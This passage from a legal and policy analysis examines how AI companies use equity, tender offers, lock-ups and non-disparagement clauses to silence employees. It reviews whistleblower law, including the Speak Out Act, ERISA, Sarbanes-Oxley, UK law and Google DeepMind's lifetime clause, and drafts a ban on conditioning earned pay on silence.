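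The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 is weaker. If an employee promised silence before a dispute over sexual harassment or assault arose, courts will not enforce the promise in that dispute. Companies can still put the promise in the contract, and people who don't know the law may obey it. Companies can also pay for silence once the dispute has begun. The Act's distinction between promises made before and after a dispute would be useful for AI staff too, because a researcher who signs on her first day can't know what she is agreeing to keep quiet about.

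In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, held that a Michigan hospital had acted illegally just by offering 11 furloughed workers severance in return for broad promises of confidentiality and non-disparagement. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing the board's new reasoning. In February 2025, the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the decision. The withdrawal did not overrule the decision, but a board with different members could do so.

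The decision offers AI researchers limited help, even while it stands. Labour law protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, but it excludes supervisors and may not cover warnings about a product's danger to the public.

### Pension benefits that a company cannot take back

A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), already makes pension benefits nonforfeitable once an employee has worked for a set number of years. Her employer can't then take them back for criticising it, or even for misconduct that led to her dismissal. She doesn't have to prove the employer's motive, since no motive would make the forfeiture lawful.

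Equity grants usually fall outside this rule. ERISA covers plans that provide retirement income or defer pay until the end of employment or later, while RSUs typically vest and pay out during the job. The Labor Department's regulations treat most such awards as bonuses. An employee could argue that a company systematically defers pay if it lets hardly anyone sell before leaving, but OpenAI has let current staff sell more freely than former staff. ERISA's vesting rules also exempt unfunded deferred-pay plans for a select group of managers or highly paid employees, which might include many AI researchers.

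ERISA's reach is disputed. A federal judge concluded in 2023 that it covered Morgan Stanley's deferred pay for its financial advisers, but the Labor Department disagreed in 2025. Employee stock ownership plans clearly count as pension plans, so an employer cannot cancel a vested account in one because its owner spoke out.

### A proposed clause against impeding disclosures

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a version of Rule 21F-17 to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Their clause would forbid employers to "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" anyone from doing what the Act protects. The ban would apply to imposing, maintaining or enforcing any agreement "that could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict such activity".

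That last phrase would let a court consider how a nervous employee might read a vague contract. OpenAI's old condition that sellers comply with "all applicable company policies" did not mention criticism, but a former employee could reasonably have read it as a warning against criticizing the company.

The clause protects only what the rest of the Act protects, so a contract could still forbid newspaper interviews unless Congress also adopted Gitau and colleagues' amendment on public disclosure. The fines they drafted apply only to violations of the bill's subsection on retaliation. A company could therefore be fined for the wording of a contract only if Congress put the new clause in that subsection or extended the fines to cover it.

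### Drafting a direct ban

A broader law could forbid companies from making earned pay, or the chance to turn it into cash, conditional on silence. The design below combines features of the laws above and does not come from any bill.

Earned pay should include vested shares and options, RSUs awaiting delivery, profit participation units and deferred bonuses. It should also include access to any share sale that the company arranges or approves. Otherwise a company could switch from threatening to cancel units to threatening to block their sale, as OpenAI did.

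Companies could also try to relabel pay. Suppose a company cuts its usual equity grant from $400,000 a year to $300,000, and promises $100,000 for each year of service to anyone who signs a non-disparagement agreement on leaving. After four years, $400,000 depends on the signature. To prevent this, the law could treat any sum promised in an offer letter or pay plan as earned. That would also cover some ordinary severance plans, but the company could still offer something extra when an employee leaves.

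A ban on making earned pay conditional on silence should cover all lawful speech. A company has no more right to withhold vested equity from someone who calls its managers incompetent than from someone who calls its models unsafe. Covering all lawful speech would also mean that courts don't have to decide what counts as safety.

The rule can be looser when a company offers new money in exchange for silence. Since 1990, federal law has required employers who want a worker aged 40 or over to waive age-discrimination claims to offer something beyond what they already owe. The worker gets at least 21 days to consider the offer and seven to change their mind. Under a similar rule, a company could offer a departing employee with $2 million of vested equity an extra $150,000 for a promise not to disparage it. If she refused, she would keep the $2 million but not receive the $150,000. Even if she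 accepted, the promise should not cover reports to authorities or statements about illegal conduct or substantial and specific dangers to the public.

A law against making pay conditional on silence should make exceptions for trade secrets, classified information, and technical details that would help an attacker, such as an unfixed security flaw. The company could still sue or ask a court for an urgent order, but it should not be able to freeze someone's equity based only on its own accusation.

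Penalties need to reflect the amount of pay at stake. A company with 500 exit contracts would owe $500,000 at Foot Locker's rate of $1,000 per agreement, or $12.5 million at D. E. Shaw's rate of $25,000. It would owe $50 million if the penalty were 10% of the pay that each contract put at risk and the average leaver held $1 million of equity. The company should also have to write to everyone who signed, since people who don't know that a promise is void may still keep it. D. E. Shaw had used its releases since 2011 but tried to reach only the people who had signed one since March 2017.

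Public enforcement varies over time, so anyone who received the illegal offer should be able to sue, including people who refused it. A fixed payment, perhaps $10,000, would spare them from proving the dollar value of their silence. State attorneys general and the Labor Department could bring cases on behalf of people who don't want to come forward.

### The ban and the five company actions

| Company action | What the ban would stop | What the company could still try |
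|---|---|---|
| Cancel equity | Cancellation for speaking or for refusing to promise silence | Alleging some other misconduct |
| Buy equity back | Buybacks that criticism triggers | Using a right to redeem at any time for any reason |
| Refuse a transfer | Consent that depends on silence | Refusing without giving a reason |
| Exclude or limit a seller | Sale terms that require silence | Leaving a critic off the list |
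| Change the rules or demand a signature | New promises of silence in exchange for earned pay or access to a sale | Adding a very broad confidentiality term |

The ban would change the law most for new agreements. Ordinary contract law may allow a company to trade a place in its next tender offer for a promise of silence. The ban would prohibit that trade and void any such promise.

Unlike section 206.5 of California's Labor Code, the ban would cover both promises of silence and access to share sales. Nobody would have to decide whether a profit participation unit is a wage.

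### Objections to a ban

A well-paid researcher with no wish to criticise anyone might happily accept a larger grant in return for silence, and the Delaware courts' respect for freedom of contract rests partly on such choices. But the people whom a warning might have protected have no say in the agreement, and the researcher makes it before she knows what she will learn. The ban would still let her agree to some kinds of silence in exchange for new money when she leaves, when she would better understand what the promise covers.

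Employers might also settle fewer disputes, or pay less, if they can't require silence. If a company would pay $200,000 to settle a harassment claim quietly but only $120,000 without secrecy, an employee who never meant to speak would be $80,000 worse off. California's exemption for negotiated settlements and New York's deference to the complainant both respond to this problem. The problem is a reason to be careful about restricting offers of new money for silence, but it doesn't justify making vested equity conditional on silence, because the employee owns that equity whether or not she settles.

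Companies could fairly complain about a vague limit on "safety" speech. Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Settles With Two Sigma for Supervisory Failures and Whistleblower Rule Violations* records a similar complaint, that the SEC enforced its rule aggressively without always explaining which terms were legal. Standard wording, like the sentence California prescribes, would help, but it could protect a company only if the rest of the contract were consistent with it. Otherwise, firms could repeat Two Sigma's mistake. Under the draft above, the question of which terms are legal would arise only for new money.

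A ban is least effective against a company that hides its motive. Such a company could delete every reference to speech from its documents, keep its "sole discretion" over share sales and exclude critics from them. Former employees would still have reason to fear speaking, but would no longer have a document to show a regulator. The ban would also need either a retaliation law that also protects public criticism and makes the company prove its reasons, or sale rules that leave the company no discretion over individual sellers.

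## What a stock-market listing changes

A private company can keep a critic out of a share sale because it arranges the sale. Once its shares trade on an exchange, she can sell hers through a broker, and the company doesn't choose who can sell.

Two leading AI developers became listed companies, or part of one, in 2026. SpaceX listed in June, and PitchBook (2026) describes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as a division of SpaceX. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026), an average of about $44 million each, though early employees surely hold far more than recent ones.

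OpenAI is still private. In June it said it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus but that "it may be a while" (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). By late October, observers expected it to list in 2027 (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

### Anthropic's lock-up

Employees usually can't sell their shares on the day their company lists. The banks managing the offering ask existing holders to sign lock-ups to keep heavy selling from pushing down the price. The customary period is 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Many companies also write a similar promise, called a market stand-off, into their equity grants, so a former employee may have agreed to it years earlier.

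Anthropic released its shares in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes these figures from the prospectus:

| Date | Shares that holders may start to sell |
|---|---|
| First trading day | Up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

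Further releases follow over the next year, roughly every two weeks after each earnings report. The lock-ups and stand-offs cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that holders could still receive from options, RSUs and convertible notes. By 2 February, holders will be free to sell only about a tenth of those shares.

The first release let directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, sell up to 10% of the group's locked-up securities, subject to other conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Former staff were in the same group as current staff, so they did better than former OpenAI staff had in OpenAI's tender offers. Anthropic's staff sale earlier in the year had been open only to people with at least a year's service, according to Outlook Business'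 *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*.

A lock-up can still allow the banks or the company to treat holders differently. In most offerings, the lead banks (Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to Anthropic (2026)) can release a holder early, and companies can often waive their own stand-offs. US brokerage rules require a bank to announce an early release in advance for a director or officer, but not for an ordinary employee. A company could therefore quietly arrange early releases for favoured staff and none for a critic. The critic could still sell when the lock-up expired, whereas a private company can exclude her from every tender offer it holds.

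Waiting to sell shares can cost employees a lot of money, but it affects critics and loyal employees alike. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the following day at $88.30, so 5,000 locked-up shares lost $116,000 in value. If OpenAI lists in June 2027 with a 180-day lock-up, Andrew Ho, who left the company in July 2026, will first be able to sell about 17 months after leaving.

### What a company can still do to traded shares

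Once the lock-up ends, a company can no longer stop a holder from selling her shares or limit how many she sells. If it makes a tender offer for its own shares, the SEC's all-holders rule now requires it to include her.

A listed company also loses most of its power to refuse a transfer. Before the listing, Anthropic's board had to approve every sale of its stock. Even then, Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) predicted little enforcement, because a legal fight could have delayed the offering. Shares issued before a listing may carry a legend, a note in the share records that restricts resale, and a holder may need the company's help to remove it. But Delaware law makes a company liable for unreasonably delaying a transfer it has a duty to register, so she has a much better claim than she would over a tender offer.

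A forced buyback at the market price does little harm once the shares are listed. If a company redeemed a critic's shares at $88.30, she could buy the same number on the market the next day, though she might owe tax on the gain. Some SpaceX documents allowed a buyback at $0 after a dismissal for cause. A listing does not by itself cancel such a term, and a buyback at $0 would still hurt her as much as forfeiture.

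A company can also cancel employees' equity after a listing if the grant documents allow it. LKQ was listed on Nasdaq when it won its claim to the proceeds from the shares of Rutledge, a former plant manager. A listed company could try to enforce a non-disparagement condition in the same way.

The company has little opportunity to demand a new signature from someone whose shares are already in her own brokerage account. It has more when it still owes her shares under vested RSUs, or when she holds unexercised options. Many private companies' RSUs require both a period of employment and a listing or sale of the company, so a listing can turn a former employee's units into shares for the first time. The company should deliver those shares without asking for anything beyond tax and account details.

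### Unvested grants, clawbacks and trading windows

A listing helps former employees more than current ones, who still have equity to earn. At $88.30 a share, an employee with 20,000 unvested shares would lose about $1.8 million if the company dismissed her. Public trading may even increase the pressure on her, because she can check the value of those shares every day. Coxon gave up unvested equity when he left Anthropic two months before it listed.

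The board or its pay committee usually administers these grants. Anthropic calls itself a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from the usual requirement to have an independent pay committee. An employee who thinks the company cut her grant because of her criticism may therefore have no independent committee to review the decision.

Listed companies must have a clawback policy for executives' pay, but it does not cover an ordinary researcher whose RSUs vest over time. Many large companies voluntarily go further and allow clawbacks for misconduct or harm to the company's reputation. Public criticism could plausibly count as reputational harm, so a guarantee for vested equity is still useful after a listing.

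A listing at least lets employees read more of the terms that apply to them. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed equity plans and severance terms among 33 exhibits to its registration statement. OpenAI's exit agreements, by contrast, became public only after Kokotajlo refused to sign them. But US exhibit rules focus on pay plans and on contracts with directors and senior executives, so a company does not ordinarily have to file the exit agreement it gives a researcher.

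Most listed companies also restrict when their staff can trade. They typically close trading for several weeks around the end of each quarter and reopen it after publishing results. These closures apply equally to critics and other staff. Some employees also need approval for each sale, which gives a compliance officer some discretion over whether they can sell. When employees leave, company trading policies largely stop applying to them, but insider-trading law still applies.

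That law creates a problem for whistleblowers. Suppose a researcher learns that her company has hidden a safety failure serious enough to matter to investors. She can't legally sell before the news is public, so she may have to speak first and then sell at a lower price. If she holds $2 million of shares and the price falls 5%, she loses $100,000 by speaking. That loss is much smaller than the $800,000 in the earlier example of a former employee who feared exclusion from a tender offer, and the company can't increase it to punish her.

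She can reduce the risk with a trading plan under SEC Rule 10b5-1, which sells shares automatically on terms she set when she had no inside information. Employees who are not directors or officers must wait 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale. A plan therefore helps only if she adopted it before discovering the failure.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and AI danger

A listing also gives staff whistleblower protection under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The section covers employees of companies that have registered shares with the SEC or must file public reports, and employees of subsidiaries in those companies' consolidated accounts. It should cover Anthropic's staff and, through SpaceX, xAI's. It will not cover OpenAI's staff until the company lists.

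An employee is protected if she reports what she reasonably believes is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of an SEC rule or of federal law on fraud against shareholders. She can report to a federal agency, to Congress, or to a supervisor or someone else at the company with authority to investigate. The burdens of proof are the same as in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

She has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, twice the usual period under the aviation law on which that bill relies. If she wins, she can get her job back, with back pay and other damages, but the Act does not double the back pay. The company can't make her waive these rights or arbitrate the claim.

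Section 806 protects employees who report a danger only if they reasonably believe that the company also misled investors or broke one of the other listed laws. Without such a belief, an engineer who tells a senator that a model could help someone make a biological weapon has no claim under it. A listing makes it easier to connect a danger to misled investors, because the company has to tell investors much more. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October contained 94 pages of risks, by Parekh's count. If a company tells investors that it tests every model before release, and an engineer knows that it skipped a test, her report may well concern securities fraud.

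A company's candid disclosure can weaken an employee's legal position. If a prospectus already warns that the company's models might cause a catastrophe, an employee who repeats the warning is not reporting a deception. The law helps her most when the company has told investors something false, and little when the company has accurately described the danger and continued anyway.

Section 806 also doesn't protect statements to the press. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with its financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California and Washington state held that the section did not protect the auditors, because the statute does not list reporters among the recipients it covers.

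Former employees' equity is also harder to protect under section 806. The Labor Department's rules count former employees as employees, but the section forbids discrimination in the "terms and conditions of employment". A company could argue that acting against someone's equity years after she left has nothing to do with her employment. The AI bill addresses this argument by adding the word "post-employment".

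The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The Act already applies to private companies, so a listing affects its protections less.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google has been publicly traded since 2004, now through its parent company, Alphabet. Staff at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, can therefore sell vested shares without waiting for a tender offer. In November 2026, the Washington Post reported that some of the laboratory's UK staff were protesting against contracts that barred them for life from criticising the company.

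The dispute grew after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over Google's military AI work. She told the BBC she had decided to ignore the restriction. Colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion. Many had accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

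A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the restriction to former employees. Google also removed the post-employment ban from contracts for new hires, but IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that it left existing contracts unchanged. The staff want Google to remove the ban from those contracts too, so that they don't have to rely on the executive's assurance.

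The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google told the Post it doesn't plan to enforce the agreement after people leave. OpenAI used similar wording in 2024. The researchers' concern is still reasonable, because a company can change its plans. One employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

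British law already makes part of the clause void. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, no contract can stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, and the Act covers information about likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. It can also protect disclosures to the press under stricter conditions, for example if the worker has already told the employer and going public is reasonable. Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects disclosures to the press. But someone who thinks Google shouldn't sell AI to armed forces may be expressing a moral objection rather than disclosing a danger, in which case the Act may not protect them.

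None of the reports suggests that Google threatened anyone's equity. A critic who has left can keep and sell her vested shares, so she does not face the financial penalty for speaking that OpenAI's staff feared. Google could still sue her for breach of contract, seeking damages or a court order to stop her from speaking. In England the losing side usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, so the threat of a lawsuit, and of Google's legal bill if she loses, can deter her even if she would probably win.

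An employee who can sell her shares can use the money to pay a lawyer if she is sued over lawful criticism, but only a change to the contract or a signed release would remove the risk of such a lawsuit. Google has changed the contract for new hires, so two researchers doing the same job may have different rights when they leave, depending on when they joined.
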